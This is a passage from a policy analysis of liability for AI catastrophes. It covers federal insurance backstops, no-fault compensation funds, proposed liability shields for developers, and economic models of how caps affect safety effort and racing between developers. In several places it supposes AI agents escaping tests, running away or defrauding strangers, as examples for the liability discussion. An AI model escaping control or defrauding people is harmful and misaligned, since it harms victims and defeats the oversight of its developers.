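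Pricing should be easier for these uses than for Trout's catastrophes. A fleet of autonomous cars produces a claims record within months, which insurers can compare with that of human drivers. Government cover could help a new product through its first years, when there is little claims data. Once insurers know how often claims occur and what they cost, the case for public money weakens, and Henson's program would need a rule for returning the business to them.

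### The staged backstop from CSIS

In September 2026 CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses that a single model failure spreads across thousands of insurance customers. Cover would be layered as in nuclear insurance. Private cover would pay the first $500 million or so, and an industry pool would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only after both ran out, so insurers and developers would keep a financial stake in preventing accidents. The dollar figures come from a July 2026 report by 37 authors at insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organization RAND.

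CSIS prefers its own plan to terrorism reinsurance. Its July report warned that the terrorism program works as a subsidy in practice, and cited evidence that the program had encouraged moral hazard. The CSIS plan would still be more generous than current nuclear law, which has no funded federal layer.

CSIS would introduce the backstop in stages because it wants better information first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Federal and state officials would identify which AI losses businesses cannot insure. Congress could then decide whether a backstop is needed and, if so, how large to make it.

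The law would also have to specify the kind of model failure that qualifies, the minimum loss and the official who certifies it. CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as an example of the problems vague wording can cause. The two sides fought until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

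Incident data would help less with pricing than CSIS suggests. A thousand reports of false invoices are little help in estimating the chance that one model will disable a payment network. If Congress waited for a record of catastrophes, the backstop would not be in place for the first ones. Congress could instead pass the law early, set a modest federal limit, and raise it as evidence accumulated.

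CSIS proposes no charge for the federal backstop, although the risk of a payout has a cost even if the payout never comes. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion payout, for example, has an expected cost of $20 million a year. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing, but this ignores the expected cost.

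Several parties to these recommendations have an interest in them. Insurers and developers would gain from a federal layer of cover above their own. Fathom, the nonprofit that funded the CSIS report, developed the system of licensed private auditors that the report also recommends.

### Who would pay, when and for what

In this table, a dash marks a term that Henson's abstract leaves open.

| | Trout | Henson | CSIS |
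|---|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Catastrophes that insurers cannot take on | Harm from new AI products, such as vehicles and health care tools | One model failure that harms thousands of insurance customers |
| Who pays before a loss | Developers, through a fee for each training run | — | Buyers of private insurance |
| Who pays after a loss | Government | Government-backed insurance | Private cover, then the industry pool, then government |
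| Basis of the government's price | Survey of experts | Pricing model | No charge proposed |
| When it would start | Before a covered training run | — | After better data and a coverage map |

The CSIS layers and Trout's advance fee would work well together. Suppose the government covered up to $20 billion above an industry pool, and the chance of a full payout was between 0.1 and 1 percent a year. The fair price would be $20 million to $200 million a year. Five developers sharing the cost equally would each owe $4 million to $40 million a year, which companies that raise billions from investors can afford.

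A legislature could therefore charge the higher price from the start and give discounts to developers that passed independent inspections of their monitoring and testing. Trout mentions a related option, in which the government requires security measures without trying to price the risk. A crude fee would still be useful alongside those requirements, because developers would have to pay more to run more agents. With a limit of $20 billion, taxpayers would also know the most they could lose under the program, which they cannot know with an expected bailout.

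## Paying victims through a fund in exchange for immunity

Government cover helps ensure there is money to pay a judgment, but the victim still has to win one. A no-fault fund pays anyone who shows a qualifying harm, without a lawsuit over blame. In return, the company behind the harm usually gets immunity from most lawsuits. Congress has made this exchange several times, with results that range from generous to almost worthless. Some recent AI proposals would give developers immunity without creating a fund.

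### The childhood vaccine program

By the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year against the makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, up from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Congress had better evidence that vaccine makers needed liability protection than it had for the reactor industry in 1957, because vaccine companies had already left the market.

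Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, an injured person must claim against the federal government before suing a manufacturer:

1. The claimant files in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, where one of up to eight special masters decides the case. The government defends the claim, and the manufacturer takes no part.
2. The special master checks a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. A severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot qualifies, for example. The law then presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves another cause.
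3. If the injury is not in the table, the claimant must prove causation with medical evidence, but not fault.
4. The program pays for medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 of pain and suffering. It also pays the claimant's lawyer, win or lose, as long as the claim was reasonable.
5. A claimant who rejects the result can sue the manufacturer, but only on narrow grounds. *Bruesewitz* ruled out any claim that the vaccine had a bad design.

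A tax on vaccines finances the fund. The rate is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a shot against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. The fund has collected far more than it has spent and holds over $4 billion.

By mid-2025, people had filed more than 28,000 claims. The program had decided about 25,000 and paid about 12,000 of them, at an average of over $400,000. Most payments were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine had caused the injury.

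The main disappointment has been how slowly claims are decided. The Act gives a special master 240 days to decide, but GAO reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. More than 5,000 of them alleged that vaccines had caused autism, and the court took from 2002 to 2010 to reject that theory through test cases.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that the vaccine program delivers 85 percent of its money to victims, compared with about 50 percent for lawsuits. That is an advantage, but the comparison covers only the cost of delivering money, so a fund could do well on it while rejecting nearly every claimant.

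### Emergency countermeasures

The fund for COVID-19 vaccine injuries comes close to replacing lawsuits with compensation. Under the PREP Act of 2005, the US health secretary can issue a declaration protecting the makers and distributors of emergency vaccines, drugs and devices from almost every lawsuit except one for willful misconduct. Injured people can claim from the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress finances from the federal budget.

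The terms are much harsher than those for childhood vaccines. Claimants have one year from the date of the shot to file. They pay their own lawyers and get nothing for pain and suffering. Health department officials decide each claim, and no court can review the decision. Claimants need "compelling" medical and scientific evidence of causation unless a table lists the injury, and by mid-2024 the department had not written a table for COVID-19 vaccines.

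By June 2024 the program had received more than 13,000 claims, nearly all of them about COVID-19. It had decided about a quarter and found fewer than 100 eligible. It had paid about $6.5 million since it began, an amount the childhood program pays out in less than three weeks on average. Many of the rejected claimants had missed the deadline or sent no medical records, and other claims may have had no merit. Even so, people with good claims had to meet a very high standard of proof and had no other way to seek compensation.

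### The September 11 fund

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund 11 days after the attacks, in a law that also limited the airlines' liability to their insurance. Families could claim from the fund or sue the airlines, but not both. Causation was rarely in doubt, since a family only had to show that a relative had died in the attacks. Injured survivors had to show that they were at one of the sites and got medical treatment soon afterward.

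Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, based each award on lost earnings plus a standard sum for suffering, then subtracted life insurance and other benefits. The Treasury paid the awards, whatever the total. In less than three years the fund paid about $7 billion to 2,880 families and 2,680 injured people. The families received just over $2 million on average.

About 97 percent of eligible families chose the fund. Around 95 families sued instead and settled for roughly $500 million in total, or more than $5 million each on average, but the last of them didn't settle until 2011. The fund was generous and Congress had made suing less attractive, so the high take-up doesn't show that victims prefer funds in general.

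Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011, with a fixed budget, for people who had become ill from the dust of the attacks. The budget soon proved too small for the claims for cancer and lung disease. In February 2019 the fund announced that it would cut awards by 50 to 70 percent, and Congress removed the budget limit that July. An AI fund with a fixed budget could also run short if thieves exploited stolen medical records years after taking them.

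| Fund | Who pays | Claims filed | Share of decided claims paid | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines, 1988 to mid-2025 | Flat tax on each dose | Over 28,000 | About 48% | Often several years |
| Emergency countermeasures, to June 2024 | Federal budget | Over 13,000 | About 3% found eligible | Three-quarters still waiting |
| September 11, 2001–2004 | Treasury, without limit | About 7,400 | About 75% | All within three years |

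### Why a flat levy does not reward safety

After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress began financing the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund with a levy on every barrel, which started at 5 cents and later rose to 9 cents. The fund pays for cleanup and damage when the spiller is unknown or does not pay.

Refiners and importers pay the levy. At 9 cents a barrel, a refiner that receives 100 million barrels a year owes $9 million. If it spent $2 million on inspecting the tankers that deliver its oil and halved the chance of a spill, it would still owe $9 million. Similarly, a vaccine manufacturer pays a tax of 75 cents however many injuries its product causes, so vaccine safety depends heavily on federal licensing and monitoring. A levy on each hour that AI agents run would have the same weakness, because it would not fall if the agents became safer.

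The oil fund preserves some incentive to prevent spills in another way, because it can pay victims first and then bill the spiller, up to any limit on the spiller's liability. With a similar AI fund, victims would lose the right to sue, but the developer could still owe the fund for the harm its model caused.

### Which AI harms could go in a table

A table of injuries works best when the claimant can prove the loss and its timing from ordinary records. Some AI harms fit this well. A first attempt might look like this:

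| Loss | What the claimant would show | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Files or databases destroyed by an agent | Logs that place the agent in the system shortly before the loss | Whether an ordinary software fault did it |
| Money moved without permission | Bank records and the agent's login | Whether the account holder had approved it |
| Sales lost in an emergency shutdown | Membership of a closed network and past accounts | How much the business would have sold |
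| Illness from an engineered germ | A diagnosis of that strain | Whether a model helped to make it |
| Self-harm after long use of a chatbot | Chat records and medical history | Nearly everything about the cause |

Listing the shutdown would help businesses that lost money because of a precaution. The nuclear test excluded victims like these at Three Mile Island. Self-harm doesn't belong in a table, because a person in distress may have many reasons for it, and the number of days since their last conversation with a chatbot can't show whether the chatbot caused it. Families in self-harm cases would do better in court, as long as the fund did not take away their right to sue.

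Each claim depends on whether the model caused the incident and whether the incident caused the claimant's loss. The answer to the first question is the same for every claimant, so the agency that hears a developer's challenge to the trigger could decide it once. Administrators could then use the table to decide the second question for each claimant. In the germ example, investigators might need months to establish the model's role, but after that each patient would need only a laboratory report.

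Individual hearings would be too slow for a widespread failure. If a faulty model corrupted the accounts of 20,000 small firms, and eight special masters each decided 200 cases a year, the last firm would wait more than 12 years. Standard amounts for common losses, like those in Fukushima's settlement guidelines, would let clerks pay most claims and leave hearings for the unusual ones.

### What disappears when discovery ends

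A lawsuit produces evidence as well as money. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. But the vaccine program allows only the discovery that a special master orders. Because the manufacturer is not a party, a claimant has little chance of learning what its scientists knew.

This would matter more for AI. Vaccine makers must give the federal drug regulator their trial results before they can sell a vaccine, while frontier developers disclose much less about how they train and test their models. If engineers had warned that an agent could escape and managers ran it anyway, a lawsuit might be the only way for outsiders to find out. Without one, other developers would also lose the chance to learn from the mistake.

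A public investigation can uncover some of the facts that lawsuits would have brought out. Most September 11 families gave up the right to sue, but a national commission with subpoena power examined the attacks and published its findings. An AI statute could require a similar inquiry after each large incident and deny immunity to a developer that destroyed or withheld its logs.

### Proposals that offer protection without a fund

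**Ball's certified developers.** Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join and have one of these bodies audit it every year. In exchange, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

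The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball thinks people should still be able to sue if, for example, a model escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the 2026 breach, but victims of a criminal who used an OpenAI model usually could not sue the company.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and to electricity. People defrauded by phone cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that AI will have so many uses that, without a similar limit, its developers would be liable for almost anything anyone does. He also worries that juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, and that lawyers would pursue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable one. Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up, ran partly on an Anthropic model, so Anthropic would have been the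 easiest target for a lawsuit over it.

The comparison with telephones is weak in one important respect, because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a phone company doesn't shape what callers say. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for tasks such as making safeguards hard to bypass and monitoring for illicit requests. The developer can therefore prevent the harm from some kinds of misuse more cheaply than anyone else. Ball answers that the auditors would check such safeguards, so the plan depends on how good the auditors are.

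He also suggests limiting the full shield to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, either the developer would have no protection, or courts would presume that it took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

Ball's plan remains a proposal, though it has influenced legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) traces Fathom's model legislation to it. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and OpenAI has since hired him as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

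Fathom sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become one of the private bodies that would certify AI models and applications under it. The March 2025 version of the bill went further than Ball's plan. It gave both developers and deployers of certified AI a defense to any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date without burdening companies with bureaucracy.

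The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer under the bill. Lawyers for injured consumers argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards, so a company needs a special defense only when the standards are bad.

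McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. By January 2026, the provisions listed in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) included neither the defense nor the presumption.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, without a liability shield. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for recognizing expert auditors, but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, which is close to how the consumer lawyers had described existing law.

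In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Senate, 2025), a federal bill to give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in their work. Developers would have to publish their models' specifications, and professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) argues that the bill does not grant blanket immunity and that disclosure would help professionals choose their tools.

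The RISE Act would move liability toward the user, the opposite direction from nuclear channeling. A patient whose doctor carelessly followed a bad recommendation could still sue the doctor, who probably has malpractice insurance. But if a careful doctor could not have spotted the error, the doctor would not be negligent and the developer would be immune, so the patient would get nothing. The bill had no cosponsors and had not moved since it was introduced, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

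Illinois SB 3444 offered the widest protection for the worst accidents. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for a critical harm unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also meet the publishing condition by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

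Because of the threshold, a negligent developer could owe less for causing more damage. One that caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but one that caused $1.1 billion would owe nothing. Under an ordinary $1 billion liability cap, the second developer would still owe $1 billion.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, saying the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, pointed out that a company's state of mind is typically irrelevant under the law on highly dangerous activities, whereas this bill would require victims to prove recklessness or intent.

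A month later, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had only stayed silent on it. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the bill's sponsor had called it an OpenAI initiative. In April the bill was in a Senate committee, and the legislature's record shows no vote on it by then. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, and it requires leading developers to have yearly outside audits, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

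| Proposal | Protection | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | No tort claims over misuse by others, with exceptions for serious misconduct | Pass yearly audits | Proposal |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Defense to all but intentional misconduct | Get the model certified | Dropped |
| SB 813, as signed | None; an audit counts as evidence | Nothing | Signed September 2026 |
| RISE Act | Immunity when professionals use the model | Publish specifications | No movement by April 2026 |
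| SB 3444 | No liability for critical harms unless reckless or intentional | Publish safety documents | In committee in April 2026 |

### Whether victims get anything in return

People injured by vaccines give up a lawsuit in exchange for a claim on a compensation fund. Under Ball's plan, the RISE Act and SB 3444, developers give the public audits or documents in exchange for immunity, but people who are still injured receive nothing in return. The best defense of these proposals is that safer models would injure fewer people.

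Suppose AI misuse would do $1 billion of harm a year under ordinary law, and victims would recover 30 percent of it from developers, leaving them with $700 million of losses. If a shield ended those recoveries, certification would have to prevent more than 30 percent of the harm to leave victims as a group better off. Ball's plan could leave them better off if victims of misuse would rarely win against a developer anyway. The Illinois bill required little beyond published documents, so it seems unlikely that it would prevent 30 percent of the harm.

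Weil doubts that certification would make models much safer, because developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis and competed for business by being lenient. A liability shield also gives developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if the government revokes a lax certifier's license, every developer certified by that company would lose protection at once. That would make developers warier of lenient certifiers, but the government would need enough expertise to notice the leniency. Ball wants private certifiers partly because he doubts that a government regulator could keep up.

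Weil prefers compulsory insurance, under which an insurer that judges a developer safe has to pay if that judgment is wrong. He accepts that this incentive weakens for catastrophes larger than the insurer could cover. Connecticut's pilot program takes a middle course, in which certification helps a developer in court but doesn't give it full immunity.

A certified developer could also pay into a fund for victims of misuse, at a rate that fell as its audit results improved. Victims would receive some compensation for losing the right to sue, and the developer would have a reason to exceed the minimum standard.

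## How a cap changes safety effort and the race between developers

A liability cap can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent an accident by reducing the share of the cost it expects to pay. Critics conclude that caps make companies reckless. Trout replies that a high enough cap does little harm, because bankruptcy limits a company's losses anyway. Either side can be right, depending on how rich the developer is and what its next precaution would cost.

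### What a developer saves by being careful

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), which would cause a loss *L*. Society does best when the firm minimizes the full cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

Under strict liability, an uninsured firm minimizes its own cost instead:

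*x* + *p*(*x*) × *E*

The firm's exposure, *E*, is the most it can lose, which is the smallest of the harm, the cap and the firm's assets. Shavell's model has no statutory cap, but Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats a cap as the same kind of limit as the firm's assets. The firm buys a precaution if it costs less than *E* multiplied by the reduction in the probability of harm.

Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. That would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion. But if the developer can lose at most $20 billion, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $200 million, so it declines. It would accept only if it could lose more than $30 billion. At $40 billion, for example, its expected loss would fall by $400 million.

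Other precautions are worth buying only if the developer's exposure is higher. The second and third rows below each assume that the developer has already bought the first precaution and no other.

| Precaution | Cost | Value to society | Exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance from 2% to 1% | $300 million | $1 billion | $30 billion |
| Cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% | $400 million | $500 million | $80 billion |
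| Cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion | $200 million | $500 million | $70 billion |

The third precaution might be a system that shuts down runaway agents within minutes. A developer with a $40 billion cap would gain nothing from this system, because the developer would owe $40 billion whether an accident caused $50 billion in damage or $100 billion. Caps therefore weaken the incentive to contain an accident more than the incentive to prevent one.

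### When a cap makes a developer less careful

A $20 billion cap has no effect on a start-up with $15 billion of assets, which would decline the first precaution even without the cap. Without the cap, a company with $150 billion would pay for the first and third precautions but skip the second, which saves only $250 million once the third has halved the damage. With the cap, it pays for neither the first nor the third. The objection that caps encourage recklessness is therefore strongest against low caps for rich companies.

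Raising the cap to $40 billion leads that company to buy the first precaution but not the third. A high cap does no harm only if every worthwhile precaution costs little relative to the risk it removes. Nobody has a list of AI precautions and their costs, so Trout's claim that raising liability above some level doesn't make developers more careful remains a guess.

The cap can also remove the threat of bankruptcy. Suppose a developer has $25 billion of assets and its owners expect future profits worth another $50 billion. An uncapped $100 billion judgment would cost them all $75 billion, so a precaution that halves the risk saves them $750 million in expected losses. Under a $20 billion cap, the company can pay and stay in business. The same precaution then saves only $200 million, and the owners decline it. Chief Justice Burger argued that the risk of bankruptcy would still give a utility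 reason to be careful, but that argument fails if the cap is low enough for the company to survive.

Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so care saves it more than it would under strict liability. The developer with $20 billion at stake expects to pay $400 million if it is careless, so it buys the $300 million precaution to avoid that liability entirely. Shavell concludes that judgment-proof firms take better care under negligence than under strict liability. That depends on the court knowing which precaution the firm should have taken, which is hard with a new kind of AI system. Still, a legislature that combines strict liability with a low cap could get less care than ordinary law provides.

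Liability also affects whether a developer goes ahead with a project. Suppose a training run would earn the developer $1.2 billion and benefit nobody else. With only the first precaution, it would cost society $1.3 billion: $300 million for the precaution and $1 billion in expected harm. A developer whose liability is capped at $40 billion would count only $700 million of that cost and go ahead. The run might be worthwhile if the public also gained from the model, which is why Trout wants to keep insurance affordable.

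### What insurance adds

Compulsory insurance can correct these decisions if the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes. In Shavell's model, a firm that must insure the whole loss pays a premium equal to the expected harm. If the premium falls when the firm takes care, the firm chooses the right amount of care and undertakes only worthwhile projects. If the insurer can't observe care, the fully insured firm takes no care.

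Shavell gives the example of a nuclear utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. The utility might cut back on safety inspections or staff training that did not affect its premium, whereas without insurance it would at least have had its own $200 million at risk. Insurers can check equipment more easily than conduct. For example, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer had installed a monitoring system but would have more trouble finding out whether engineers acted on its alerts.

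Trout proposes requiring about $2 billion of cover. For a developer with $40 billion at stake, the first precaution saves $400 million, and only $20 million of that would come through the insurer. A policy this small would create little moral hazard, but premium discounts would also change few decisions. Its main effect on safety would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

### When insurers act as regulators

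Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance makes people safer overall only when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Those efforts include inspections, policy conditions and research, and the moral hazard grows with the size of the policy. Insurers' efforts can outweigh it only if something, such as limited assets, competition or overconfidence, was already pushing the firm away from the right level of care.

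Several conditions make this more likely:

- The policy is large. Insurers told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more of their attention.
- The insurer specializes in the industry or belongs to its customers, so it understands the risk.
- One insurer covers most of the market. When several compete, a rival can win over a customer after someone else has paid to make it safer. A single insurer also has no stake in which developer wins the race.
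- Liability is clear and strict. Otherwise, helping a customer avoid blame may be cheaper than helping it avoid accidents. Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden.

Insurers are less effective at encouraging safety when claims arrive long after the accident. Asbestos claims arrived decades after workers breathed in the fibers, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behavior. A similar problem would arise if thieves used an AI model to steal data and exploited it years later.

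Some of the evidence fits this account. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. Research suggests that pollution insurance sometimes increased small, frequent releases but reduced catastrophic ones. These findings support Trout's focus on catastrophes, though insurers know far more about oil spills and leaking tanks than about rogue AI agents.

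### Which developers could absorb a large loss

Trout tests whether developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which he takes as the most that commercial insurers could feasibly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, with annual revenues of about $30 million and $100 million, could not.

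It was harder to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment. OpenAI's investors valued it at $300 billion, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion in 2024. After a disaster it might have raised more money, or its investors might have pulled out. These finances change quickly. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, though that would not have covered the judgment.

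Trout concluded, to his surprise, that the race for customers and the founders' optimism were bigger problems in the industry than companies' limited assets. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

This finding weakens his earlier case for a cap set well above what developers could pay. For a company with $300 billion of net assets, such a cap would be well above $300 billion, more than his illustrative figure of $200 billion.

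A $20 billion test also shows little about larger disasters. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage. An AI accident on that scale could bankrupt OpenAI, and perhaps only the largest technology companies could compensate victims in full.

### How lower liability can speed up a race

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Each company still has to worry that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

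*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. Each chooses a speed between a full stop and a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady pace below that maximum. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, even without government orders. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

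In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their own future profits. The paper notes that firms would find restraint easier if they also bore some of society's losses. A simple extension of the model shows how a liability cap could undo that effect. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Each firm discounts future profits at 12 percent a year, and racing carries a 3 percent yearly chance of disaster.

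| What each firm owes after a disaster | Value of racing | Value of keeping pace with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| 10 times its annual profit | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| 4 times its annual profit, because of a cap | 17.6 | 14.3 |

The values are illustrative multiples of current annual profit. Full liability makes mutual restraint slightly more profitable than racing, but the cap makes racing more profitable. Even under full liability, each firm would have to resist the temptation to pull ahead alone.

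That temptation grows if firms can hide what they have built. In the model, a longer delay between developing a capability and releasing it lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Inspections that revealed unreleased models would therefore help developers restrain one another under any liability rule.

### Whether shared losses restrain rivals

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence and finds that a loss falling equally on everyone does not slow anyone down, however large it is. This is a reason to doubt one argument for making developers pay for each other's accidents, which is that each would then want the others to slow down.

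Suppose the first of two firms to deploy a system wins $8 billion. Whichever firm goes first, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of them $50 billion. On average, a firm gains $3 billion by deploying first and loses $5 billion by waiting. The $8 billion gap equals the prize, and a worse disaster would not change it because both firms would lose the same amount.

If the prize were only $2 billion, a firm that deployed first would expect to lose $3 billion, but waiting would still be worse. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region", because firms deploy even though they expect a loss.

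But liability that falls only on the firm that deploys can deter it from going first. In the $8 billion example, an extra $100 billion of liability would add $10 billion to the expected cost of going first, so the firm would wait. Capping that liability at $40 billion would reduce the added cost to $4 billion, and the firm would deploy. In Tan's full model, liability removes the suicide region once it reaches the combined losses of both players. Tan also suggests making the winner share the prize, which would reduce the reward for going first.

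Making developers share liability for each other's disasters can strengthen the incentive to release first. If a firm would owe $15 billion toward a rival's disaster, waiting would cost it another $1.5 billion on average. Under the $40 billion cap, this would raise the advantage of going first from $4 billion to $5.5 billion. Friedman expects firms in that position to monitor and discipline each other rather than race, but they can do so only if they have some power over a rival's release.

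The two models differ mainly in whether one firm's restraint does any good. In Tan's model, waiting leaves the danger in place because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing, and its rival can see that it has paused. Shared losses are more likely to slow developers under those conditions, which is another reason to combine any industry pool with inspections.

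Even full liability would leave some pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, danger to others and the contest for the prize. Liability acts mainly on the danger to others. Developers may also pass the cost of liability on to customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a case in which making the model's provider liable raises the fees it charges other businesses but leaves everyone's safety investment unchanged.

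### What happened in other industries

It is hard to tell from nuclear power whether caps reduce care, because every large commercial reactor in the United States has been under the same cap. The oil and gas industry provides better evidence. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds or otherwise show that they could pay for environmental damage. About 6 percent of producers left the market almost immediately, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes improved sharply. The largest producers did not cut production, probably because they already expected to pay for most of the harm they caused.

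*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) examined a state that closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent because insurers' prices gave owners a financial reason to close or replace old tanks. Insurers can look up a tank's age and construction in minutes, but they have no such simple guide to how dangerous an AI model is.

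Medicine provides direct evidence on caps, since many American states limit damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 and found that preventable injuries in hospitals there gradually rose relative to those in other states. But in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found no evidence that such caps made care worse.

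The medical results are mixed, and malpractice caps affect ordinary cases in which insurance pays most of the damages, whereas a cap on AI liability would matter only after a catastrophe, when much of the money might come from the developer. The Texas study is the closest match because it concerns companies that could avoid paying for their own accidents. It supports requiring developers to show that they can pay, but it did not examine a statutory cap.

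### The part that licensing and plant losses played

Even with capped liability, American reactor operators had two reasons to be careful. They needed a federal license and had to pass inspections, and an accident could destroy their own plant, as one did at Three Mile Island.

If regulation requires the $300 million precaution, a developer has to buy it whether its liability exposure is $20 billion or $100 billion. But Shavell points out that regulation does not make firms pay for the harm that remains. The developer in the earlier example would take the required precaution and still go ahead with a training run that cost society more than it was worth.

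*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four things to consider when choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers understand their models better than any government does, which favors liability. But a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, and victims may struggle to prove that its model was responsible, which both favor regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A cap weakens liability, so regulation has to do more to ensure safety.

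AI has only part of the regulation that accompanies the liability cap in the nuclear model. California and New York require safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois requires yearly outside audits. These laws can expose a careless developer, but none requires a license to train or release a model. The NRC, by contrast, could order the Peach Bottom plant to shut down.

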